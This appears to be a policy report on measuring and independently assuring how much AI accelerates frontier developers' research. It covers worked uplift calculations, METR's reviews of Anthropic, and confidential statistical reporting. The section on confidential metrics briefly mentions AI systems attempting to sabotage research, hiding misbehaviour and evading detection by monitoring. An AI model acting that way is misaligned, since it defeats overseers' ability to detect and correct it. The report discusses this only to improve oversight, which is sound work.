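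Companies may also leave things out to protect trade secrets. IFRS S1 lets a company omit commercially sensitive information about an opportunity in limited circumstances, as long as it discloses that it has used the exemption. The exemption does not apply to risks. Faster AI research is both an opportunity and a risk, so a developer could call its uplift an opportunity and withhold it.

An AI standard should therefore require every developer to report a short set of figures, even if the developer considers them immaterial or secret. The level of detail could still depend on materiality, so a team of five might not need its own line.

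### A one-page acceleration statement

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) urges frontier developers to build standardised systems for monitoring how far AI automates their research, in formats that would allow wider sharing. Its recommendations do not specify a format. The example statement below, for an invented developer, follows the rules in this and earlier sections.

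| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Standard figure** | **Labour uplift of 1.36** |
| Company's headline figure | 2.66 |
| Activity definition | Projects that meet the R&D criteria, including their routine supporting tasks; coding for released products does not count |
| Boundary | Every business in the consolidated accounts |
| Scopes | Agent hours per month: own models 5,000, purchased AI 1,000, contractors' agents 400 |
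| Baseline | The same staff doing the same work without AI; time shares from 2022 timesheets |
| Combining rule | Same work: hours without AI ÷ hours with AI |
| Range | 1.20 to 1.48 |
| Reliability grade | C, because the speedups come from a staff survey |
| Changes since the last report | Product coding no longer counts; last year's uplift restated from 1.42 to 1.25 |

The standard figure comes from the 40-hour week in the previous section. Half of the 16 coding hours went on released products, and excluding them leaves a research week of 32 hours. Coding makes up 25% of that week, and waiting for experiments and thinking make up 37.5% each.

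| Activity | Research hours without AI | Speedup | Research hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Waiting for experiments | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Thinking | 12 | 1.2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **32** | | **23.6** |

The uplift is 32 ÷ 23.6, or 1.36. The reconciliation starts there, as the SEC's staff would want, and works up to the headline.

| Step | Change | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard figure | | 1.36 |
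| Include coding for released products | +0.23 | 1.59 |
| Average the speedups by old time shares | +1.07 | 2.66 |

The headline of 2.66 falls to 1.59 once the developer combines time correctly, using the same-work rule, and to 1.36 once it removes product work. Most of the gap appears to come from the combining rule, but the split depends on the order of the steps. If the developer removed product work first, the average would fall from 2.66 to 2.08, and switching to the same-work rule would then take it to 1.36. Product work would account for 0.58 of the gap instead of 0.23. Expressing the steps as multiplications would not help, because the factors also change with the order, so a standard would have to fix the order.

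The range comes from assuming that AI makes coding 3 to 8 times as fast and thinking 1.0 to 1.4 times as fast. The coding estimate looks much less certain but affects the uplift less. Varying it alone gives an uplift of 1.30 to 1.39, while varying only the thinking estimate gives 1.25 to 1.44. A developer that wants a narrower range should therefore study how AI affects thinking, which is also the hardest part to measure.

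The line for changes prevents a false trend. Suppose that a year earlier AI made coding 3 times as fast and thinking 1.1 times as fast, and the developer reported an uplift of 1.42 because it still included product work. Without a restatement, the uplift would seem to have fallen from 1.42 to 1.36. With product work excluded from both years, it rose from 1.25 to 1.36, an increase of about 8%. The headline, which used the average in both years, rose by 45%, from 1.83 to 2.66.

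A statement for progress speedup could use most of the same lines. The developer would give the method for fitting the trend instead of the combining rule, and would add the slope for each period.

### Why two correct statements can still differ

Suppose a rival uses the same agents, gets the same speedups and follows every rule, but does a kind of research that needs more programming and shorter experiments. Its staff used to spend 50% of their research time coding, 25% waiting and 25% thinking. Its uplift is

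1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.25 ÷ 1 + 0.25 ÷ 1.2) = 1.79.

AI saves the rival more time because more of its work is the kind AI speeds up, so neither company has made a mistake. Requiring both companies to use the same time shares in the standard figure would give them the same uplift and hide that difference.

Readers may still want to know how much of the gap comes from the mix of work. Health statisticians handle a similar problem when comparing death rates in countries with younger and older populations by recalculating both rates for the same mix of ages. If both developers publish their time shares and speedups, a reader can apply the first developer's shares to the rival's speedups, which gives the rival a figure of 1.36 for the first developer's mix of work.

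That calculation assumes that the speedups would stay the same if the work changed, which can't be established from the research each company actually did. The rival's agents may be five times as fast only because its code is simple and easy to test, and they might do much worse on the other developer's projects.

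## Having the figures independently assured

A developer could fill in every line of the one-page statement and still get the numbers wrong, by accident or on purpose. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's speedup figures were all self-reported and unaudited. Companies that publish accounts or emissions figures often pay an outsider for assurance, which is a formal conclusion on whether the figures follow stated rules.

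### What an assurance engagement needs

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the main international assurance standards. An engagement under them needs:

- a responsible party, which answers for whatever the practitioner examines (here, the developer)
- an independent practitioner, who reaches a conclusion for other people to use, such as investors or regulators
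- suitable criteria, meaning rules for measuring and presenting the figures that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable
- sufficient appropriate evidence
- a written report with a conclusion

AI research figures mainly lack criteria to be checked against. Nobody can check whether 3.1 agent-workdays is correct until there is a rule on whether an agent's waiting time counts. Assurance standards are less of a problem, because the IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000, already covers almost any subject that a practitioner can measure against such rules.

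Usually the company calculates a figure and an assurance practitioner checks it. In a "direct" engagement, the practitioner does the measuring too. METR has done something like both at Anthropic. It reviewed the company's risk reports, and in November 2026 it published its own estimate of Anthropic's progress speedup.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the level of a financial audit, and the practitioner does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a higher risk of missing something. For a developer's acceleration statement, the difference might look like this:

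| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Ask how the developer collects logs and timesheets | Also test the controls that keep them accurate |
| Agent hours | Compare the total with earlier months and ask about surprises | Also trace a sample back to the logs and compare the total with computing bills |
| Estimates | Check that the method follows the rules and is the same as last year's | Also test the data and assumptions, or make a separate estimate |
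| Conclusion | Nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong | In the practitioner's opinion, the statement follows the criteria in all material respects |

Suppose a developer reports 5,000 agent hours a month. A practitioner giving limited assurance might notice that the total had jumped by 40%, ask why, and accept the answer that staff had just received a better agent. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner could read the logs for 100 hours chosen at random. If 8 of those hours were spent on product work, the best guess would be that 400 of the 5,000 did not belong in the total. The practitioner would probably take a larger sample and then ask for a correction.

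The IAASB's standard for emissions since 2013 has been ISAE 3410, which sets out the procedures for the two levels of assurance side by side. It also requires practitioners to tell readers that emissions figures are inherently uncertain, partly because the science behind emission factors is incomplete. Its successor, ISSA 5000, covers all kinds of sustainability information and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although practitioners may use it earlier. A company that reports by calendar year will therefore first need it for its 2027 figures, published in 2028.

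Both levels allow for small errors. In the EU's emissions trading system, verifiers treat errors as material once they reach 5% of a plant's reported emissions, or 2% for the largest plants. A 5% limit would be too loose for a speedup near a threshold. If a developer reports a speedup of 1.95 when the correct figure is 2.04, the error is below 5% but keeps the developer under a threshold of 2. An AI standard should treat any error that moves a figure across a threshold as material.

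### Whether assurance has improved environmental data

*Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures* (Moroney, Windsor and Aw, 2012) scored the environmental reporting of large Australian companies. Companies with assurance scored higher, but scores did not differ significantly between those assured by accountants and those assured by consultants. *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality* (Ballou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate earlier sustainability figures, and interpreted this as a sign that assurance practitioners find mistakes and prompt companies to improve their methods.

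Both studies looked at more than emissions, and both are weakened by the fact that companies mostly chose whether to buy assurance. Companies that keep careful records may be more willing to have them checked, so some of the apparent benefit of assurance may come from record-keeping that was already good.

Carbon credits show the limits of independent assurance more clearly. Outside verifiers had approved the projects whose credits Probst and colleagues found to be mostly worthless. A verifier can confirm that a project followed an approved method for setting its baseline, but if the method permits an exaggerated baseline, the credits will still pass.

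### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the closest any AI acceleration figure has come to being independently assured. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it reviewed, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

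METR got more access than it had expected, Brinsa reports, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Against the IAASB's list, the assessment looks like this:

| Element | METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | Anthropic supplied the data, but METR made the estimate |
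| Independent practitioner | METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled its access |
| Suitable criteria | No standard existed, so METR chose its own methods |
| Sufficient evidence | Extensive records and interviews, but no tests of unreleased models |
| Written conclusion | Public, but without most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

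Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. An assurance practitioner would call this a limitation of scope and, if the missing evidence could matter, would have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. METR similarly disclosed the change and left the question open.

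The redactions affected the main findings. METR explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the removed information. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

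Cotra points out that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Critics of that judgement therefore have to argue from general models of research, as Tadepalli did when he put AI's share below half.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. He also wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

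Secret evidence is normal in assurance, and readers of a company's accounts never see the auditor's working papers. But they know which rules the auditor applied, investors can sometimes sue a careless auditor, and in the United States a public board inspects the audit files of listed companies. METR's readers have none of these protections. Published accounts also include intermediate figures, such as revenue and the main costs, whereas Anthropic removed key intermediate measures. A standard could let a developer keep its logs and training methods secret but should require every line of the acceleration statement to be public.

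### A missing survey answer

In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found a more ordinary kind of error. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

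Five of the 16 people initially chose an option above "unlikely", the lowest. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance that it did meet the threshold below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up.

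In its original review, METR listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It removed the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it published both versions. Financial auditors also get companies to correct mistakes before publication, but the public rarely hears about them. METR's practice is better for a new field because other developers can learn from the error.

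Correcting the count did not make the survey much more informative, because the lowest option covered every probability below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher or a 1% chance. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey may also have nudged staff towards low answers. They read in it that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would probably have asked for the messages.

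METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. For example, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report raised a problem that a recount could not have found. The public version put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR derived 1.97 from the private version. Benzinga noted at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in its public assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

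Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR read the private version during its November assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The dispute was about how close Anthropic was to its early warning threshold and how Anthropic described this to the public.

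A practitioner could have objected to the wording, because a statement can mislead even if it is literally true. But that would have been a matter of judgement, and Anthropic could have replied that its best estimate was below two. A reporting standard that required a central estimate to two decimal places, with a range, would have avoided the argument, because readers would have seen how close the figure was to the threshold and that the range extended above it.

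### Errors that assurance cannot catch

These cases suggest a rough division between problems that a practitioner can find and problems that the standard itself has to prevent:

| Problem | What a practitioner can do |
|---|---|
| A missing survey answer counts as a "no" | Compare the total with the individual answers |
| The logs contain some sessions twice | Trace a sample and compare the total with computing bills |
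| Last year's figure uses an old definition | Recalculate it |
| A figure just under 2 appears as "less than 2" | Object, with much more force if the standard requires a central estimate |
| The developer assumes fast progress without AI | Check that the assumption is reasonable and consistent, but not that it is true |
| The standard counts lines of code | Confirm that the count is right |

Assurance can confirm that a figure is accurate without showing that it is a good measure of research acceleration. Tom's Hardware reports the results of a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. An assurance practitioner could rerun the test and confirm the 52-fold speedup. But the result would be very weak evidence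 of how much faster Anthropic develops models, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

An official standard could make a poor measure harder to challenge. Assurance practitioners must normally judge whether the criteria are suitable, but they may presume they are if a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. If such a body adopted lines of code as its measure of productivity, an accounting firm would have little reason to refuse to assure figures based on it.

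Assurance does not reduce scientific uncertainty. Even if an assurance practitioner found no mistakes in the scores behind METR's speedup estimate, the estimate's confidence interval would be just as wide.

### Four levels of AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify companies' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It does not single out research speed, but one of its examples of a claim to verify is a training compute figure, and checking that would require similar records and access to checking a research acceleration figure.

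Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less trust in the company's statements, with a view of the whole company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
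| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out material deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered research across the company and unreleased models, but depended on records Anthropic chose to provide.

The levels address deception more directly than the accountants' two levels. Even reasonable assurance can miss a determined fraud. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. A developer that wanted to stay below a safety threshold could hide some of its agents' logs, and an auditor who sampled the rest would find nothing wrong. Comparing the logs with total computing use would make this harder, so this comparison should be compulsory for any figure that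 triggers an obligation.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because AI systems can change within days or weeks. METR's review of the February Risk Report, for example, covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR completed the review's two versions on 27 April, Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, to which the conclusions did not apply. A developer should therefore state the newest model that an assured speedup figure covers, and stop quoting the figure as current once most staff have a stronger model.

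### Payment, independence and expertise

A listed company normally pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and these organisations could gain work from the auditing it proposes.

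METR avoids the fee problem by taking no money from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. But a company can still put pressure on an unpaid evaluator by refusing access. METR needs Anthropic's permission to do the work, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's power over METR's text has also varied between projects. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit that summary. In October, the terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) allowed Anthropic to block publication.

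| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February Risk Report | A confidential supplement and answers from staff | Could redact or block it, but did neither |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit it, with METR approving the final text |
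| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal Risk Report | Could redact or block it, but did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The terms have since improved in one respect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received this access and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment shows that a company that gives up its veto can still decide how much of the reasoning readers see.

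Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also helps its own clients adopt Anthropic's models. American rules generally bar auditors from direct business relationships with the companies they audit. A standard for AI assurance would need a similar rule, or at least full disclosure of such relationships.

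Every developer could pay into a common fund, from which an outside body would hire and assign the practitioners. This would weaken the link between payment and approval, because developers could no longer choose a lenient practitioner. The body would need enough expertise to tell good work from bad. Developers would still have to grant access, so the rules would have to specify what practitioners can see.

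Assessing five developers every quarter would take only about 12 full-time specialists if each assessment took as much effort as METR's did, but few people can do this work and developers want to hire them too. During METR's assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Accountants' ethics rules also require auditors to tell their firm about job talks with a client, and the firm may then take them off the engagement.

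Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without enough expertise could work in consortia, and that the field should set up an accreditation programme. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can revoke accreditation. To protect secrets, a few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

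A consortium could divide the work of assuring acceleration figures. An accounting firm would check hours, costs and the company boundary, which it already knows how to do. AI specialists would decide whether the projects in a sample count as research, rerun some of the benchmarks and test the assumptions behind estimates. Limited assurance would be a realistic start for the whole statement, but any figure that determines whether a safety obligation applies should have reasonable assurance from the first year.

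## Collecting figures in confidence and publishing totals

Developers will not publish everything under their own names, however good the reporting format or the assurance. How they divide their computing power is one of their most sensitive secrets. Statistical offices collect similar secrets from companies through surveys, promising never to reveal individual answers and publishing only totals. The law often requires companies to respond.

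### How the American survey works

In the United States, the main source of such totals has been the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). NCSES reports that the Bureau selected 46,000 companies for the 2023 survey, out of about 1.16 million with ten or more employees. Companies known to do a lot of research are always in the sample. The survey goes to one coordinator in each company, who collects answers from accountants, personnel staff and research managers.

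Companies must answer, and U.S. census law (section 224) sets fines of up to $500 for failing to do so and up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer. In 2023, 29% of the selected companies gave no usable answer. But among companies known to do research, those that did answer accounted for about 94% of past spending.

In return, the U.S. Code's *Information as confidential; exception* (2024) protects the answers companies give. Officials may use them only for statistics and may not publish anything that would let a reader identify one company's data. Only sworn staff may look at individual returns. Other government agencies cannot demand a company's own copy of its return, and courts cannot admit that copy as evidence without the company's consent.

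The Bureau runs several hundred automated checks on the returns. About two thirds detect sums that do not add up and answers that contradict each other, and the rest flag unusual values for an analyst. Staff contact the company if something looks wrong, and estimate the missing figure if that fails. For example, some companies reported little or no research when experts expected a lot. Several were contract laboratories and government contractors that had recorded research for customers as a cost of sales. Analysts asked the largest of them to submit their surveys again.

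The Census Bureau has since merged this survey into a broader one. The last separate survey covered 2024, according to the Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*.

### When a total gives a company away

A total can reveal a company's figure even if it names nobody. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Offices therefore usually require at least three contributors, but this is not enough when one or two companies are much larger than the rest. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, describes two further rules:

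- **Dominance rule:** the office withholds a total if the largest few companies account for more than a set share of it.
- **p% rule:** the office withholds a total if all the companies except the two largest add up to less than a set percentage of the largest company's figure.

Suppose four developers spend $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million a month on running research agents in one year. In another year there are only three, which spend $60 million, $38 million and $2 million a month. The monthly total is $100 million in both years. The office sets the dominance limit for the two largest companies at 75% of the total, and p at 10%.

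| | Four developers | Three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two largest | 80% | 98% |
| Dominance rule | Withhold | Withhold |
| Sum of the others, against 10% of the largest | $20 million against $5 million | $2 million against $6 million |
| p% rule | Publish | Withhold |
| The second-largest developer's estimate of the largest | $70 million, 40% too high | $62 million, 3% too high |

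The last row shows the danger both rules are meant to prevent. The second-largest developer can subtract its own spending from the total to get an upper limit on what the largest spent. This limit is a poor estimate of the largest developer's spending with four developers, but nearly exact with three.

The handbook prefers the p% rule because it compares the possible error with the largest company's own figure, whereas the dominance rule compares it with the total. The choice of rule matters even if the two are equally strict in principle. By the handbook's formula, a 75% dominance limit corresponds to a p of about 33%. The total could then be published only if the smaller developers spent at least $16.7 million between them. They spend $20 million, so the p% rule would still allow publication.

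The handbook also says that offices must keep the percentages in these rules secret. A reader who knows the exact rule can learn something about the companies' sizes from a missing total.

### Too few developers

Ordinary research statistics cover thousands of companies, so statistical offices can withhold a few figures and still publish most of their tables. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and the largest may be far ahead of the others. Under the usual confidentiality rules, an office might have little left to publish, and a country with one or two developers could not publish any total.

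Breakdowns are even harder to publish. Suppose the four developers spend $6 million, $1 million, $0.3 million and $0.2 million on agents that work on safety research. The two smallest amounts add up to $0.5 million, which is less than 10% of $6 million, so the office has to withhold the safety total of $7.5 million. It must also withhold the $92.5 million for all other research, because anyone could subtract that from the $100 million total to get the safety figure. Readers would learn the overall total but not how much of it went to safety.

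Voluntary publication makes the problem worse. If the developers that spend $30 million and $15 million announce their figures, the smallest developer can subtract those and its own $5 million from the total and find that the largest spends exactly $50 million. AI developers like to announce impressive numbers, so an office would have to check what each had already made public before it released a total.

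Companies can also give an office permission to publish a total that might expose them. In the example with three developers, the office would need permission from more than the largest, because the largest could still use the total to estimate the second-largest's $38 million closely. If both agreed, the office could publish, since the total reveals almost nothing about the smallest. Asking for permission is practical with so few developers, but it lets the largest ones block publication.

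### Other ways to publish

**Ranges.** From 2017 to 2021, the American survey replaced most withheld figures with a range, which NCSES considered more useful than a blank, but it went back to blanks in 2022. The range need not be very wide. For the three developers, the upper end has to be at least $104 million, because the second-largest would then estimate the largest at $66 million or more, 10% too high. A standard bracket of $90 million to $110 million would be wide enough. The office should not centre the range on the true total, because readers could then take the midpoint.

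Statistics Canada has tried another method, which alters sensitive totals by a random amount instead of withholding them. It first used this method in its 2017 innovation survey so that it could release more data. The choice of method can affect how much an agency publishes. *Updated data tables* (2020) explains that Statistics Canada reissued its figures on industrial research five months after their first release, with more of them visible, because it had changed how it decided what to withhold.

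Publishing ranges or making random changes to figures works well for spending or hours, where an error of a few percent hardly matters. These methods work poorly for a speedup near a threshold, because a range such as 1.8 to 2.2 would hide whether developers had doubled their pace.

Secrets lose value with time, so a statistics office could delay publishing figures, perhaps even for each company separately. Official American figures for 2023 already took until September 2025 to come out, about 21 months after the year ended. That is far too long for AI, since code output per person at Anthropic more than tripled within two quarters. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. A delay of three to six months might be a reasonable compromise if officials saw the figures immediately.

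**An index of change.** The office could set the first year's total at 100 and publish only how it changes. This hides how much developers spend, but not how fast the largest developer's spending is growing, which is what a developer would want to hide in the case of AI acceleration. Suppose the largest of three developers increases its spending from $60 million to $90 million while the other two spend the same as before. The total rises from $100 million to $130 million, so the index rises to 130. The second-largest developer knows its own spending and can assume that the smallest adds little to the total. Even if it can only guess that the largest started somewhere between $55 million and $65 million, it can work out that the largest developer's spending grew by 48% to 52%, close to the true figure of 50%.

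Officials could see each developer's figures while the public sees none. This avoids the problem of small numbers completely, but it conflicts with the promise that makes statistical surveys work, which is that returns will not be used against the companies that file them. Under American census law, an official who learned from a survey that a developer had crossed a safety threshold could not use that return against the company. If officials could, developers would have the same reason to relabel their activities that Chinese firms have near a tax threshold.

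Governments would therefore need two separate channels. The statistical office would collect figures that could never be used for enforcement, and a safety regulator would have its own legal power to demand the figures that trigger obligations. Both should use the same definitions, or each developer would have two official figures that do not match, as already happens with the research spending that companies report for statistics and for tax relief.

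### The proposal for AI developers

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting on AI research, possibly with totals for the whole industry. They name four of their 14 metrics as promising candidates and rate how sensitive each is for companies. The last column of the table is an inference about what an office could publish if enough developers took part.

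| Metric | What developers would report | Sensitivity | Possible public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers on AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | High | Share of decisions in which AI was crucial |
| AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI systems' attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high | Number of incidents by severity |
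| Distribution of computing | Computing used for each activity, including research agents and customers | High | Percentage for each activity |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Moderate | One percentage for all developers together |

This list includes neither labour uplift nor progress speedup, so confidential reporting would add to a public acceleration statement, not replace it. The computing figures would be especially useful for converting labour uplift into progress speedup.

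Sarma and colleagues argue that governments may have to take the lead because each developer has a reason to wait for the others. A developer that measures its automation and shares the results on its own risks helping competitors, attracting regulation or damaging its reputation. They suggest industry-wide voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements that a government helps arrange.

Governments could build on existing surveys. The American survey has included questions about AI research since 2018, though its definition of AI is broad, covering everything from speech recognition to product recommendation. The same legal protection could cover a new section for frontier developers.

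Publishing percentages instead of amounts can still reveal a developer's figures. Suppose three developers spend $10 billion, $6 billion and $1 billion on research, of which $8 billion, $4.5 billion and $0.5 billion goes to computing. Their joint capital share, the fraction of their combined research spending that goes to computing, is 76.5%. If the second-largest developer knows the others' total spending from their accounts, it can work out that the three spent $13 billion on computing. It can then subtract its own $4.5 billion to find that the largest spent at most $8.5 billion, which is only 6% above the actual amount.

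Incident counts could be far too low because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems may try to avoid detection. If one developer installs better monitoring and finds 30 incidents it would previously have missed, the industry total might rise from 40 to 70 even though the systems behave no worse. The office would know where the increase came from, but readers would see only the total. The office could also publish the number of developers with comparable monitoring.

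Inconsistent definitions arguably do more harm in a total than in separate figures, because readers of a total cannot exclude a developer that used an unusual definition.

### Figures that outsiders cannot check

When a developer's figures are public, people it did not choose can scrutinize them. Outsiders could challenge METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, even though redactions hid much of the evidence. They could not challenge a single industry total in the same way. Rivals, who know best where a competitor might have interpreted the rules in its own favor, would not see its figures either.

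Mistakes in confidential data can also last for years. In the 2023 American survey, some companies stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of research, which made the total meaningfully lower. NCSES did not revise the earlier years, and readers cannot tell which companies had been overstating their research or by how much.

One argument for confidential reporting is that a statistical office sees far more than the public would. It has every developer's return on the same form, so it could notice and query a developer that reported ten times as many agent hours per chip as the others, perhaps because that developer had counted a model's practice during training. An independent practitioner could also check the returns before developers submit them. Outside researchers could still have some access, as they do at the Census Bureau, which lets approved researchers work with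 individual returns in secure data centres. Developers would also have less reason to exaggerate, because their individual figures would not be published.

Without confidential collection, there may be no figures at all. According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier developers stopped disclosing in 2024 how much computing they used to train their models. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' estimates of automation, inferred from indirect signs, to be far less reliable than developers' own monitoring.

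This defence is convincing for figures on computing and incidents, which developers would otherwise keep secret, as long as the penalties are large enough. A fine of $10,000 would not deter a company that spends billions on research. The defence is much weaker for figures that developers already advertise, because a developer that announces its uplift can no longer claim that it should be kept secret.

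A total can also hide differences between developers, even when every figure behind it has been checked. Suppose four developers' researchers each work 100 hours, with uplifts of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4. Together they do work that would have taken 850 hours without AI, so the uplift for the industry is about 2.1. That figure is correct, but it describes none of the four developers, and it doesn't reveal the one that a government would most want to know about. A regulator therefore needs each developer's own figures, even if the public sees only the total.

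## Getting developers to adopt and follow one standard

The standards for research statistics, emissions accounting and financial reporting took between one and thirty years to come into wide use, depending mainly on who wrote the rules and who could make others follow them.

### How the three systems spread

| System | First text | Evidence of wide use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frascati Manual | 1963 | Seventeen countries collect data for 1963 or 1964 | About 1 |
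| GHG Protocol | 2001 | 92% of Fortune 500 companies that answered CDP's 2016 questionnaire use it, directly or through a related programme | 15 |
| International accounting standards | 1975 | The EU requires them for listed companies from 2005 | 30 |

The evidence differs in kind, so the last column is only a rough guide.

The Frascati Manual spread fastest because the people who agreed on it also ran the surveys, or worked closely with those who did. Many of the seventeen countries were running such surveys for the first time, so they had no old method to give up. EU law did not make the main statistics compulsory for member states until 2004.

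Companies were free to ignore the GHG Protocol, so they had to be persuaded to use it. The World Resources Institute did the technical work, the World Business Council provided access to businesses, and more than 30 companies tested the first edition before it was published. CDP, which collects emissions data for investors, then gave companies a regular reason to use the Protocol. Laws and formal standards came last, with California's disclosure law and the ISSB's climate standard both naming the Protocol in 2023, 22 years after the first edition.

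Accounting took longest to adopt a common standard. The committee that preceded the IASB issued its first standard in 1975 but could not impose it, and its early standards often let companies choose between quite different treatments. Securities regulators pressed the committee to remove many of these options, and their international organisation, IOSCO, endorsed the core standards in 2000. In 2002 the EU passed a law requiring about 7,000 listed companies to use them from 2005.

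Because there are only a handful of AI developers, they could probably agree on a text about as quickly as a small group of statisticians agreed on the Frascati Manual. But the statisticians had little to gain from a high or low figure, whereas a developer's share price and safety obligations may both depend on the speedup it reports. Similar conflicts of interest slowed standardization in accounting.

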